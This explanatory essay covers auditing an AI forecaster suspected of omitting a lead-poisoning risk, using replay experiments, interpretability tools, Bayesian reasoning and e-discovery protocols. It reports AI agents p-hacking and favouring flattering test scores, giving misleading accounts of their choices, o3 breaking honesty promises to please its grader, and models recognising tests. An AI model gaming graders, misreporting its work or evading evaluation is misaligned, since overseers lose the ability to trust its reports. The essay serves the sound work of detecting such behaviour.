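One in 16 is probably too low. Smyth and colleagues acknowledge that people may have framed their answers to hide their intentions. They interviewed investigators from only 22 per cent of the trials they had selected, and from a smaller share of the industry-funded trials (18 per cent) than of those with non-commercial funding (31 per cent). Anyone who had hidden a harm had good reason to avoid an interview. Still, the interviews make it hard to believe that most of these investigators meant to mislead. In a companion paper, *The natural history of conducting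 and reporting clinical trials* (Smyth, Jacoby and colleagues, 2015), one investigator says that "as the trial progresses the protocol fades".

Investigators can leave out a result without meaning to deceive anyone and still have a stake in the conclusion. One who blamed the word limit added that the team would have reported a significant benefit and been "waving the flag about" it. Another would have reported the missing result if it had strengthened the paper's argument or flatly contradicted it. Both articles were missing the same kind of result, an unremarkable one, but the first omission seems to have depended on whether the result helped the treatment. That would make it motivated in the sense used for forecasters, unlike the second, which depended only on whether the result was interesting.

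Twenty teams of investigators replied to COMPare's letters about misreported trials. According to Goldacre and colleagues, nearly all the replies contained inaccurate or problematic statements. Some investigators thought they could set their outcomes after a trial had begun, as long as they did so before seeing the data. Others asked readers to trust them, pointed out how hard trials are to run, or attacked the project. One team said that a word limit had kept it from fully describing two of its three primary outcomes, although its article reported 16 unplanned outcomes. Only eight teams clearly acknowledged a specific discrepancy, and six of those added caveats or further mistakes.

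Goldacre and colleagues decline to say how many of these people were mistaken and how many were defending what they knew to be wrong. They suggest a third possibility, "motivated misunderstandings", in which researchers don't fully understand the rules and don't want to learn them, because they expect to survive a single round of criticism. A forecaster's operator could easily be in the same position, so its explanation for the six missing branches is worth checking against the log even if it sounds sincere.

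The forecaster could produce the city's pattern for several reasons. It might favour approval, or it might have learned a general aversion to alarming sentences. It might also have learned to cut whatever seems to complicate a clear recommendation, like the investigator who chose data by what "best advances the story". An odds ratio of 8.5 fits all three explanations, and so would 50, because a larger ratio only makes chance a worse explanation. The city can refuse to rely on the recommendation without knowing which is true. To find out, it would have to change what the forecaster stands to gain and see whether the missing branches come back.

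## Rerunning and questioning the forecaster to tell accident from motive

The city can rerun an AI forecaster with no memory of its first report, change only what it stands to gain, and count how often the new reports include the missing branch. Nobody can run this experiment on a human author. A clinical investigator who wrote up the same trial twice, for example, would still remember the disappointing result and the reason for leaving it out.

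### What a swap can reveal

Luo and colleagues ran experiments of this kind on Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, the two research systems whose logs they audited. In one experiment, each system had to choose four of 20 benchmarks, which are datasets for testing its method. The researchers built the benchmarks to rise steadily in difficulty, gave them random five-letter names and shuffled the list for every run. In half the runs, the list also showed the best previous score on each benchmark, which was higher for the easier ones.

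The scores had little effect on which benchmarks Agent Laboratory chose. In the runs where it chose any, it took the first four on the list 82.4 per cent of the time with scores shown and 79.6 per cent without them. Because the list was in random order, this habit favoured neither easy nor hard benchmarks. If the easy benchmarks had always come first, the same habit would have looked like deliberately choosing easy tests.

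The scores did affect The AI Scientist v2. Without them, 18.0 per cent of its choices came from the easiest of five levels, close to the 20 per cent expected from an even spread. With them, 47.1 per cent did, which Luo and colleagues describe as a bias towards easier datasets. The experiment shows that the visible scores changed the system's choices, but not why. A high previous score is also harder to beat, so the system may just have favoured high numbers.

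In another experiment, the systems could report either or both of two equally sound measures of accuracy, and the researchers planted errors in the test data that lowered one measure or the other. When the instructions listed one particular measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs. It was the less flattering measure in ten of those runs and the more flattering one in the other ten. An auditor who saw only the runs where it was more flattering would have suspected cherry-picking.

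The clearest result came from swapping scores. Each system has a component that picks the most promising of several finished experiments. Luo and colleagues gave it five candidates that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data, then reversed only the test scores. Researchers are supposed to keep test data for one final check, so a sound component would have kept choosing the same candidate.

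| Candidate chosen, in 200 trials each | Original scores | Test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory: best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory: worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2: best on training and validation | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2: worst on training and validation | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Only the test scores had changed, so they must have caused the shift. The city can use the same logic by changing only the forecaster's stake.

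### The selection multiplier

*Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) uses replay to make a statistical correction. It considers a researcher who gives data to a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs its own code, and asks for a finding. The agent can try many analyses and report the one that looks best, which invalidates the p-value, the chance of getting a result at least as strong if there is no real effect. When there is no real effect, an analysis fixed in advance has a p-value of 0.05 or less only 5 per cent of the time.

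The researchers simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect on anything, and asked agents for "one compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a p-value of 0.05 or less 54 per cent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5.5 74 per cent, GPT-6.1-Sol 88 per cent and GPT-6-Luna 98 per cent.

To correct a p-value, the researchers keep the agent's code and draw many random subsamples of the data. They run the code on each and sort the subsamples into two groups, those where the p-value is at least as small as the reported one and those where it is larger. Then they restart the agent on subsamples from both groups, with the original prompt, and count how often it chooses the same analysis again. If u is the reported p-value, the selection multiplier is

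λ = P(analysis chosen, given p ≤ u) ÷ P(analysis chosen),

and the corrected p-value is u × λ. The reasoning is short. What a reader needs is the chance of a p-value this small among the datasets on which the agent would choose this analysis. By Bayes' rule, that equals the ordinary chance, u, times the multiplier. An agent that pays no attention to results has a multiplier of 1, and its p-value stays as it was.

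In practice, the researchers estimate two rates, a₁ for the favourable subsamples and a₀ for the rest, and calculate

λ = a₁ ÷ (u·a₁ + (1 − u)·a₀).

For example, they gave GPT-6-Luna the data from a well-known 1994 study of the minimum wage and jobs in fast-food restaurants. The agent reported that a higher minimum wage had raised employment, with a p-value of 0.0252. It chose the same analysis again on 143 of 1,135 favourable subsamples (12.6 per cent) and 133 of 1,850 others (7.2 per cent). The multiplier is therefore 1.72 and the corrected p-value is 0.043. Because the number of replays was limited, the corrected p-value has an upper bound of 0.052, which is just too high to count as significant.

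In tests with GPT-6-Luna, the correction cut the rate of false findings on the simulated trials from 98.0 to 5.1 per cent. On data from three published studies, with a treatment that the researchers had shuffled or invented so that it could have no effect, the rate fell from 97.1 to 5.9 per cent. When they planted a real effect, the corrected test detected it 49.5 per cent of the time if it was small and 87.9 per cent if it was larger. A test chosen in advance would have detected these effects 78.8 and 99.0 per cent of the time, so replay misses more real effects than following a protocol would.

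An agent's own account of its choices can be unreliable. In a study of immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna wrote that it was running further analyses as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision", but its multiplier was 2.42. Good behaviour on one task also does not always carry over to another. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a multiplier of almost exactly 1 on the fast-food data, yet it produced false findings in 74 per cent of the simulated trials. The city should therefore rerun its forecaster on the water plant and give little weight to a good result on another task.

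The method depends on an assumption that Gunsilius and colleagues call "trust your agent". The agent's code must do what the agent says it does, the agent must report its chosen analysis accurately, and it must judge correctly whether two analyses are the same. The city can't assume any of this about a forecaster whose reports it is investigating. It doesn't need to, because two people can read each replayed report and use the protocol's matching rule to decide whether the lead branch is there.

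Two other assumptions matter more to the city. First, the agent must choose the original analysis in enough replays to produce an estimate. The method gave none in 19 of 99 simulated trials because the agent never chose that analysis again. The city would likewise have no difference to measure if the forecaster left lead out of every run, whatever its stake. Second, the agent must behave consistently. Gunsilius and colleagues need its choices on small subsamples to resemble its choices on the full data. The city doesn't use subsamples, but its reruns need the same model version, tools and settings that produced the first report.

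### Replaying the water plant's forecaster

The city keeps the documents fixed and varies what the forecaster has at stake. (The figures about the plant are still invented.) In 50 runs, the forecaster only has to list consequences. In another 50, its folder also contains a one-page recommendation to hand over the dosing, labeled as the forecaster's own earlier work, and the city says it will publish that page alongside the analysis. An analysis that included lead would undercut the recommendation.

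The lead branch appears in 45 of the 50 runs (90 per cent) when the forecaster has no recommendation to defend, and in 20 of the 50 (40 per cent) when it has one. The fall of 50 percentage points has a 95 per cent interval of about 32 to 64 points. By Fisher's exact test, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about once in five million tries.

This comparison also deals with the objection that adverse branches may be harder to find, which the known-branch list could not settle. The branch is the same in both sets of runs and takes the same number of steps to work out. The forecaster found it 45 times in one set, so difficulty can't explain why it appeared so much less often in the other, where the documents were the same.

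With fewer runs, the city would have had much weaker evidence. If it had done five runs of each kind, a split of five of one kind against two of the other would have given a p-value of 0.17. Smaller biases take more runs to find. The city would need about 200 runs of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 90 to 80 per cent.

The logs can show where the stake had its effect. Suppose the forecaster proposed "agent reduces phosphate dose" in 47 runs of each set, but rejected it as "affects cost only" in two runs of the first set and 27 of the second. Then the recommendation hardly affected the search, but it did affect what the forecaster did with an idea after proposing it. Most of the bias in the clinical trials that Smyth and colleagues studied also entered at that later stage.

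However, the added page changed more than the stake. Its discussion of savings might have drawn the forecaster's attention away from old pipes, regardless of who wrote it. The city can check this by running more sets of 50 runs, with a different page in the folder for each set.

| Page in the folder | If lead appears in about 45 runs | If lead appears in about 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the pumps, equally long | Extra reading does not cause the fall | Any extra page distracts the forecaster |
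| The same recommendation, marked as another company's work | The forecaster leaves out lead to protect its own page | The wording steers the forecaster, whoever wrote it |
| Its own recommendation to keep the present staff | The forecaster leaves out lead only when lead contradicts its page | The forecaster cuts alarming branches whenever it has made a recommendation |

The city should decide which branches to count before it starts the replays. If it tried all nine missing branches and published only the largest fall, it would be doing what the coding agents did with their p-values. It should also control the replays itself, mix the different sets in random order and keep every run.

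The change also has to look ordinary. If the plant's folder mentioned a recommendation that wasn't there, the forecaster might react to the mismatch. In early experiments by Gunsilius and colleagues, agents noticed when the documentation gave a different sample size from the data, and spent part of their analysis trying to reconcile the two. The researchers then updated the documentation for every replay and kept agents from seeing one another's files.

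A blunt instruction such as "you want this plan approved" is probably a poor way to create a stake, because a newer model can ignore a stake that is spelled out and still respond to one that arises from the task. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated an earlier study that had told agents to adopt views for or against immigration. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the views still changed the findings. Of 18 agents with an anti-immigration view, 13 reported that immigration significantly reduced support for welfare, and 9 of 19 with the opposite view reported a significant increase. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its assigned view. Yet when asked for a compelling finding, GPT-6-Luna produced a false one 98 per cent of the time.

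### Asking about the missing branch by name

An easier test is to name the missing branch and ask for its probability. The city starts a new session, gives the forecaster the plant documents and asks for the probability that the agent will underdose phosphate and that lead at the tap will exceed the legal limit during the contract. Suppose the forecaster answers 3 per cent.

That answer shows that the forecaster can recognise the danger when somebody else describes it, but not that it had thought of the danger while writing the report. People can often pick a name from a list when they couldn't have recalled it, and Chen and colleagues found that language models, too, are generally better at judging items than at listing them. The question also supplies the hardest part of the search, the link between a phosphate pump and lead in old pipes.

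The city learns more by setting the answer beside the search log.

| In the log | High probability when asked | Low probability when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed, then rejected | The rejection conflicts with the forecaster's own estimate | It may misunderstand what the phosphate does |
| Never proposed | It can recognise the branch, but the search did not produce it, or the log is incomplete | It may lack the knowledge to find the branch |

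The lead branch belongs in the top row. The forecaster wrote it down, rejected it because it "affects cost only", and then gave it a 3 per cent chance of putting illegal levels of lead in people's water. That contradiction would be suspicious in a human expert, but it is less so here because the forecaster sorted 6,500 statements, perhaps with very little computation on each, and examined this one fully only when the city asked.

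Some models may also accept any danger a questioner names. To check for this, the city can mix in a few false branches that sound just as plausible, such as an overdose of fluoride at a plant that adds none. If the forecaster gives fluoride 3 per cent as well, the city can put little weight on its answer about lead.

The direct question tests motive better if the city asks it once with no recommendation in the folder and once with the forecaster's own recommendation there. If the forecaster answers 3 per cent the first time and 0.2 per cent the second, its stake in the recommendation has affected its estimate as well as its report. If it answers 3 per cent both times but leaves lead out of the report only when its own recommendation is in the folder, a misunderstanding about phosphate becomes a much weaker explanation for the omission.

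Asking the forecaster why it left out the branch is less useful. It can give a fluent reason whether or not that reason had any influence, as the "breadth check" did. The city can treat the reply as a hint about where to look in the log.

### Reading the forecaster's internal activity

A log and an interview both depend on what the forecaster writes. Some researchers try to avoid this by examining the numbers inside a model as it works. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team now puts more effort into tools for this because, as models improve, more of their reasoning may happen without appearing in the text. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to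 monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

One such tool is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A language model processes text in many successive layers, and the lens translates the activity in a middle layer into concepts the model seems to be representing there. To build it, its designers measured how small changes in that activity affect later calculations and averaged over many positions in many texts, but some positions add a lot of noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version, the J++ lens, which groups similar patterns of activity and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. In their tests, it more reliably revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. They ask readers to treat the result as they would a colleague's preliminary experiments.

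For the water plant, such a tool could help most with branches the forecaster never wrote down. Suppose lead doesn't appear in the log, but the lens detects "lead", "poisoning" and "refusal" while the forecaster is deciding what to write about phosphate. That would be evidence, unavailable from either the log or the direct question, that the forecaster had represented the danger and left it out.

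A reading like this wouldn't prove that the forecaster represented the danger, because the plant drawings mention lead pipes and that alone might activate the concept. Even if the forecaster did represent the danger, the reading wouldn't show that fear of a refusal caused the omission. To test that, an investigator would have to run another replay, changing only one thing by suppressing the concept of refusal inside the model, and see whether the lead branch returned.

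Researchers have already used these tools to find reasoning about graders that models never wrote down. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, cite two findings by Anthropic. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In Claude Fable 5, researchers suppressed the internal representation of the grader, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward.

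According to Lindsey, the worry that models' text will reveal less makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy these tools. The city therefore shouldn't treat them as finished. The tools also require access to the model's internals, which a city that rents its forecaster won't have. It could ask the maker to run the test, but the maker has an interest in the result. For now, a suspicious reading is a good reason to order more replays, but the city should give little weight to a clean one.

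### Whether training gave the forecaster a stake

Before the city sees any of this evidence, its level of suspicion should depend partly on how the forecaster learned. Bengio and colleagues argue that developers can train a forecaster so that it is unlikely to acquire a stake. Their argument concerns the Predictor, the part of the proposed Scientist AI that estimates probabilities.

The main premise is that training never rewards or selects a Predictor for what happens when people use its answers. The Predictor may learn to forecast that a city will reject a plan, but no version scores better because the city approves one. Developers also can't choose between saved versions by their effects in the world. The starting assumptions and data must be neutral, meaning that nobody arranged them to steer decisions. Developers can't start from an existing language model, because it would have learned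 to imitate people and their goals.

The argument then becomes one about rarity. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it, even behind the guardrail, would raise the risk of a specified harm by more than a set amount. They sort all possible Predictors into bands according to how far their answers are from the ideal ones. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training. C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make that share. At every stage of training,

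P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

As an illustration, if one Predictor in a million were dangerous in the worst band, and training could multiply that share by at most 100, the probability would be no more than one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues expect R_shell to be tiny because a dangerous Predictor must underestimate harm in many places in a coordinated way, and few patterns of error do that. They expect C_bad to be small because nothing in training favours those patterns.

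The inequality follows easily from the definitions, so the argument depends on whether the two numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either directly. Finding many dangerous Predictors in one band would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it. It is also hard to confirm from a Predictor's behaviour that its training met the main premise.

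Besides honest mistakes, the guarantee doesn't cover deliberate misuse, questions written to trick the system, manipulated data, or agents built on top of the Predictor. It only partly addresses the problem that a model may hold knowledge it can't or doesn't put into words. It also doesn't rule out a single motivated omission like the one about lead, which needs no coordination. The premises still give the city some reason to think a motive is less likely. If training never rewarded the Predictor for a city's decisions, it put no direct pressure on the Predictor to learn to influence them.

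The city would also have to check the rest of the forecaster. Suppose the operator tried several sets of prompts and kept the one whose reports customers liked best. The operator would then have selected the search for its effect on readers, even if the Predictor had no stake in anything.

Most forecasters available today come from a different kind of training, which evidence suggests can teach a model to please whoever grades it. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and learns from graded results. These versions had no safety training. Because the grader normally rewards what users want, a model that cares about its grader usually behaves just like one that cares about its users. To tell them apart, the researchers had to create cases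 where the grader and the users disagreed.

They did this by changing what the model believed. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, written as if the automated grader rewarded one thing and OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another on a version with the preferences swapped. The documents described only what each party wanted, never how an AI system had behaved, so the model couldn't copy the behaviour from them.

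In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Promise broken when the grader was said to reward finishing the task | Promise broken when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding tests with harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks, the models also sided with the grader more often as training went on, though the trend was stronger in some tests than others.

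To check the method, the researchers applied it to models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. In a test with short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. The researchers can't rule out that some other difference between the documents pushed the models one way. The o3 versions were also unfinished, and the results apply only to the kinds of task tested.

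These findings don't contradict Bengio and colleagues, because o3 went through the kind of training that their design forbids. They support the warning that rewards can give a model a stake in outcomes, but they don't show that removing rewards is enough to prevent this. If the city's forecaster is an ordinary chatbot trained on people's ratings, the city should start out more suspicious of it than of a Predictor whose developers could show that they had met the premises.

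### Putting a probability on motive

Bayes' rule combines that starting suspicion with the evidence from the replays. In terms of odds,

odds of motive after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence, given motive) ÷ P(evidence, given accident).

Suppose the city starts with a 5 per cent probability that the omission of lead was motivated, or odds of 5 to 95. It judges that a forecaster with a recommendation to protect would show a fall as large as the one from 45 runs to 20 about half the time, and one without such a motive about 5 per cent of the time. The fall is therefore ten times as likely if the omission was motivated. Multiplying the odds by ten gives 50 to 95, which is a probability of 50 ÷ 145, or about 34 per cent.

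The probability is this low because chance, which would produce such a result once in five million tries, is only one innocent explanation. The page in the folder might also have distracted a forecaster with nothing to protect, and the 5 per cent allows for that. More replays with the same two folders would only rule out chance more firmly, but the extra sets of runs would help. If lead came back in 42 of 50 runs when the page carried another company's name, the city might raise the ratio from 10 to 40, and the probability to 68 per cent. If lead appeared in only 21, the wording of the page would explain most of the fall, and the probability would return to about 5 per cent.

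The starting figure matters as much as the ratio, but it is a judgement that nobody can measure directly, so the city should show the result for several starting figures.

| Probability of motive before the replays | Evidence 2 times likelier under motive | 10 times likelier | 40 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 9% | 29% |
| 5% | 10% | 34% | 68% |
| 20% | 33% | 71% | 91% |

The city also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. The known-branch list had already shown that the omissions lean towards approval, so if the city used that to set its starting figure, it can't multiply by it again. And if the forecaster contradicts itself about phosphate when the city asks directly, that may come from the same misunderstanding that led to the rejection in the log, so the two facts together are weaker evidence than two independent ones.

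The evidence is weaker still if the forecaster recognises that it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues put the false beliefs into training documents rather than the prompt, partly because a capable model might see a stated preference as a test and do what it thought the tester wanted. They give a few hand-picked examples. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and users as a test and submitted the code that users preferred.

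Suppose a forecaster with a motive has a 60 per cent chance of recognising the city's replays as tests, and includes lead every time it does. The chance that it shows the fall would drop from 50 to 20 per cent, and the ratio from 10 to 4. A fall would then raise the probability of motive from 5 per cent to only 17 per cent, and no fall would lower it to 4 per cent. A forecaster with no motive might also leave out lead because it guesses that the city wants to see it stand by its recommendation. If that raised the chance of a fall under accident from 5 to 20 per cent, with no other change, the ratio would be 2.5 and a fall would raise the probability of motive to only 12 per cent.

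The replays can also miss a motive by varying the wrong stake. Suppose the forecaster favours giving AI systems more control, whether or not it has made a recommendation. It would then leave out lead equally often with and without the page in the folder. The city could test for this by replacing the AI agent in the documents with an outside contractor who has the same cost target and the same freedom to set doses. If lead appeared in 45 of 50 runs about the contractor and 20 of 50 about the agent, the city would have found a bias towards AI agents, though the bias might only be a habit learned from many stories about contractors who cut corners. But the city can vary only the stakes it has thought of. If lead appears in 20 of 50 runs whatever the city changes, an unusual motive and an ordinary habit both remain possible, and the probability of a motive should stay close to where it started.

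## Using a second searcher with opposed interests

The city may never learn whether the forecaster had a motive, but it can give someone else a reason to look for what is missing. Systematic reviewers have little advice on this, because their methods mostly assume that the searcher wants to find everything. Lawyers can't assume that, because in an American civil lawsuit each side has to search its own files for documents that may help the other side win.

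### How courts deal with a reluctant searcher

Lawyers call this process discovery, and *Information Retrieval for E-Discovery* (Oard and Webber, 2013) describes how it works in US federal courts. One party requests all documents on some subject. The other must make a reasonable effort to find them and hand them over, apart from privileged ones such as letters to its lawyers. The requesting party can't see the files, and Roitblat notes that the party searching them usually wants to hand over as little as necessary.

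The parties have to meet before the trial and try to agree on how to search. If they can't, a judge decides. *Rule 26. Duty to Disclose; General Provisions Governing Discovery* requires a lawyer to sign each response, certifying that to the best of their knowledge, after a "reasonable inquiry", it follows the rules. Courts can punish a party for handing over too little or for burying relevant documents among irrelevant ones. Some courts outside the United States, such as the Supreme Court of Victoria in Australia, expressly require a party to hand over documents that hurt its own case. The city could similarly require a named person at the forecaster's operator to sign the report, and require the forecaster to list every branch that counts against its own recommendation.

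Courts also order tests of the finished search. The United States District Court, N.D. Illinois, set out a detailed test in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litig* (2018). A party that used ranking software had to disclose which software it was, how it would train the software and what kinds of document it would leave out. When the party thought it had finished, it drew random samples of 500 documents it had marked as relevant, 500 that a person had marked as irrelevant and 2,000 that the software had excluded unread. A lawyer who knew the case judged all 3,000 without knowing which group each came from. The other side received the results and a copy of every relevant document the search had missed, unless it was privileged.

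The order treats an estimated recall of 70 to 80 per cent as a sign of a good search, but not as proof. The parties also had to consider whether the missed documents contained anything new and important. The city should copy the blind reading by mixing some statements that the forecaster kept into the sample of rejected ones. Otherwise the city's engineer, knowing that the forecaster rejected every statement, may go along with the rejections.

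Parties can abuse such checks, but Guha, Henderson and Zambrano (2022) conclude in *Vulnerabilities in Discovery Tech* that the right review processes can prevent this. In *Epic v. Apple*, one of the cases they list, Apple had handed over about 3.8 million documents, of which 2.2 million were versions of a single automatic email. Epic argued that Apple could pass 75 per cent recall overall while finding only 57 per cent of the other relevant documents. For example, if Apple had found all 2.2 million emails and 1.6 million of 2.8 million other relevant documents, its overall recall would have been 3.8 ÷ 5.0, or 76 per cent. The final order excluded any document that made up more than 2 per cent of the collection.

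In *In re Lithium Ion Batteries Antitrust Litig* (2015), the court let the plaintiffs check a random sample that could include irrelevant documents, but it also let the defendant replace any irrelevant document with another random one. The city shouldn't give the forecaster's operator that right, because an operator who agreed with the forecaster that "agent reduces phosphate dose" affects only cost could replace it.

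### A protocol that finds every relevant document

These checks still depend on the searcher's good faith. *Classification Protocols with Minimal Disclosure* (Dong, Hartline and Vijayaraghavan, 2022) describes a procedure that depends on it much less. Alice is the defendant who holds the documents, Bob is the plaintiff who wants the relevant ones, and Trent is a third party they both trust, such as an email provider or the court system. Trent only runs calculations and never has to judge whether a document is relevant.

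Software first turns each document into a point in space. The researchers assume that a flat boundary exists with every relevant document on one side and every irrelevant one on the other. In the simplest case, each document has a single score and the boundary is a cut-off. The procedure then has six steps:

1. Alice gives Trent all her documents.
2. Alice tells Trent which ones she considers relevant. If no boundary fits her labels, Trent sends Bob everything and the procedure ends.
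3. Trent picks out the critical documents. These are the ones Alice calls irrelevant that could be relevant even if all her other labels were right.
4. Trent sends Bob the critical documents and the ones Alice calls relevant.
5. Bob labels them, and a court settles any disagreement with Alice.
6. Trent sends Bob every other document that could still be relevant, given the labels that Bob, Alice and the court have settled.

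Suppose there are ten documents with scores from 1 to 10, and those scoring 7 or more are relevant.

| Alice says these are relevant | Trent first sends Bob | Bob finally receives |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 8, 9, 10 (the truth) | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 |
| 8, 9, 10 | 7, 8, 9, 10 | All ten |
| 7, 8, 10 | All ten | All ten |

If Alice is honest, document 6 is the only critical one. Once Bob agrees that it is irrelevant, nothing below it can be relevant. If Alice hides document 7, it becomes the critical document, and Bob and the court label it relevant. Trent then has no confirmed irrelevant document to mark the cut-off, so he has to send Bob everything. In the last row, no cut-off could put 9 on one side and both 8 and 10 on the other.

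The sixth step guarantees that Bob receives every relevant document. In that step, Trent sends him every document that at least one boundary consistent with the settled labels would count as relevant. The settled labels are correct, so the true boundary is one of those boundaries, and Bob receives everything on its relevant side no matter what Alice said. Alice does best by telling the truth, because honesty reveals the fewest irrelevant documents. Bob has to see document 6 even if she is honest, because otherwise nobody could rule out that it was relevant.

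Real documents rarely separate so neatly into relevant and irrelevant, and honest reviewers make mistakes. *Error-Tolerant E-Discovery Protocols* (Dong, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) allows for both. In the stricter of its two versions, Trent also sends Bob a random sample of the documents that Alice calls irrelevant, drawn most heavily from just below the cut-off. If the court finds that she mislabelled one, Bob sees them all. But the guarantee is weaker. For example, if there are 200 relevant documents and even the best cut-off misplaces five documents, Bob will very probably receive at least 195 of the relevant ones.

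The researchers tested their protocols on two requests for documents from a collection of 723,537. Compared with showing Bob everything that Alice reviewed, the more lenient version lowered recall by at most 10 per cent and revealed less than a third as many irrelevant documents. But they simulated an honest Alice, so the tests measure the protocol's effect on recall and disclosure, not how well it catches a dishonest Alice.

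### Applying the protocol to a forecaster

The guarantee fails in several ways if the forecaster is Alice, the city is Bob, ordinary software is Trent, and the 6,500 statements in the search log are the documents.

It depends on Alice handing over everything at the start. The researchers consider this a modest requirement because it leaves her no discretion, but a forecaster has already chosen what to put in its log before handing it over. The order in the chicken case has the same limit, since it assumes someone has already established that the collection is complete.

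Relying on the boundary can miss even branches that the forecaster wrote down. Suppose document 3 in the example were also relevant, and Alice claimed only 7 to 10. Her labels would still fit a cut-off, so Trent would send Bob documents 6 to 10, and Bob would never learn about document 3. At the water plant, "agent reduces phosphate dose" is similarly hidden among 900 rejected statements about cost that read much like it. The error-tolerant version could find it only by luck. If five of the forecaster's labels fell on the wrong side of the cut-off and the city wanted 99 per cent confidence, the 3,000th rejected statement below the cut-off would have a less than 2 per cent chance of reaching the city.

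Relevance is also harder to settle. A judge can read an email and decide whether it concerns a company's prices, but nobody can look up whether the agent will cut the phosphate. The city can instead ask its judge only whether the path is possible at this plant and ends in a harm the protocol covers. The judge can answer that from the plant drawings and some chemistry, and leave the probability for later.

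Finally, Alice tells the truth because lying would expose her private documents. A forecaster loses nothing if the city reads its 6,000 rejections, so the threat of full disclosure would not deter it. Disclosure might matter to the operator if the log contains trade secrets. In that case, a trusted third party could hold the log, draw the samples and show the city only those.

### Paying for what the report missed

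The most useful feature to borrow from a lawsuit is an opponent who gains by exposing omissions. The city's forecaster has no natural opponent, but the city can create one by paying a second searcher for each material branch that the report missed. The second searcher could be a human team or another company's AI system. An engineer from the water regulator could judge the submissions and reject any branch that is already in the report, impossible at the plant or too minor for the protocol's reporting rule. The city should first estimate the number of unfound branches from the overlap between searches, because a searcher looking for gaps in the report would distort that estimate.

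The payment needs careful design. Suppose, using invented figures, that the city pays $500 for each branch the judge accepts. The second searcher is an AI system that has found six real branches, including lead, and can write 2,000 trivial ones for 10 cents each. The judge spends ten minutes on each submission, accepts all six real branches and mistakenly accepts 5 per cent of the trivial ones.

| | $500 per accepted branch | The same, with a $30 deposit lost on rejection |
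|---|---|---|
| Average profit on a trivial branch | $24.90 | −$3.60 |
| Trivial branches submitted | 2,000 | 0 |
| Judge's time | 334 hours | 1 hour |
| Paid for real branches | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Paid for trivial branches | $50,000 | $0 |

Without a deposit, lead is one of 2,006 entries, and a judge in the eighth week of reading might well reject it. The deposit does the same job as a court's penalty for handing over too many irrelevant documents. If R is the reward, d the deposit and p the chance that the judge accepts a branch, submitting it pays when pR is greater than (1 − p)d, or when

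p > d/(R + d).

With a $30 deposit, the searcher profits on average from any branch with more than about a 6 per cent chance. With a $500 deposit, the threshold rises to 50 per cent, so a pipe fitter with a vague worry about old pipes would keep quiet. The city could let each person submit ten branches without a deposit, which would limit the number of submissions at no cost to a human searcher.

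AI systems may give a judge too many wrong suggestions even if nobody rewards them for it. When Chen and colleagues asked models to complete lists with missing items, the largest model did better than the smaller ones, but only by adding many items that didn't belong.

A searcher can also collect more money by splitting one branch into several, so the judge should apply the protocol's merging rule before the city pays. The reward should depend on severity, or a searcher will look for easy branches about taste instead of difficult ones about poison. The judge must rate the severity, because the searcher would always rate it high.

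### What critics and debaters find in experiments

Recent experiments have not tested paid searchers on the consequences of a plan, but several have measured whether a second AI system finds what the first one missed. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) apparently written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by Claude found 64 of the errors (42.7 per cent), while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85 (56.7 per cent). The mixed pair beat two reviews by GPT-5.4 by a margin small enough to be chance, so GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a better reviewer, not because it was different from Claude.

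Of the study's five types of planted error, a missing function is the closest to a missing branch. In a single review, GPT-5.4 found 58 per cent of factual errors but only 21 per cent of missing functions. A judge would also have many other points to check, because on average only 29 per cent of the points it raised matched a planted error, though some of the rest may have been real flaws. Software did the matching and Song did not check it by hand, so the exact rates are uncertain.

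A critic that finds a flaw must also convince the judge that the flaw is real. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model answered a coding or logic problem, and a critic agreed or disagreed with the answer. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. In three of five combinations of models, the judge scored 7 to 16 percentage points higher with the critic than when it heard only from the model that gave the answer. With the critic, judges accepted fewer wrong answers and rejected right ones about as often as without it.

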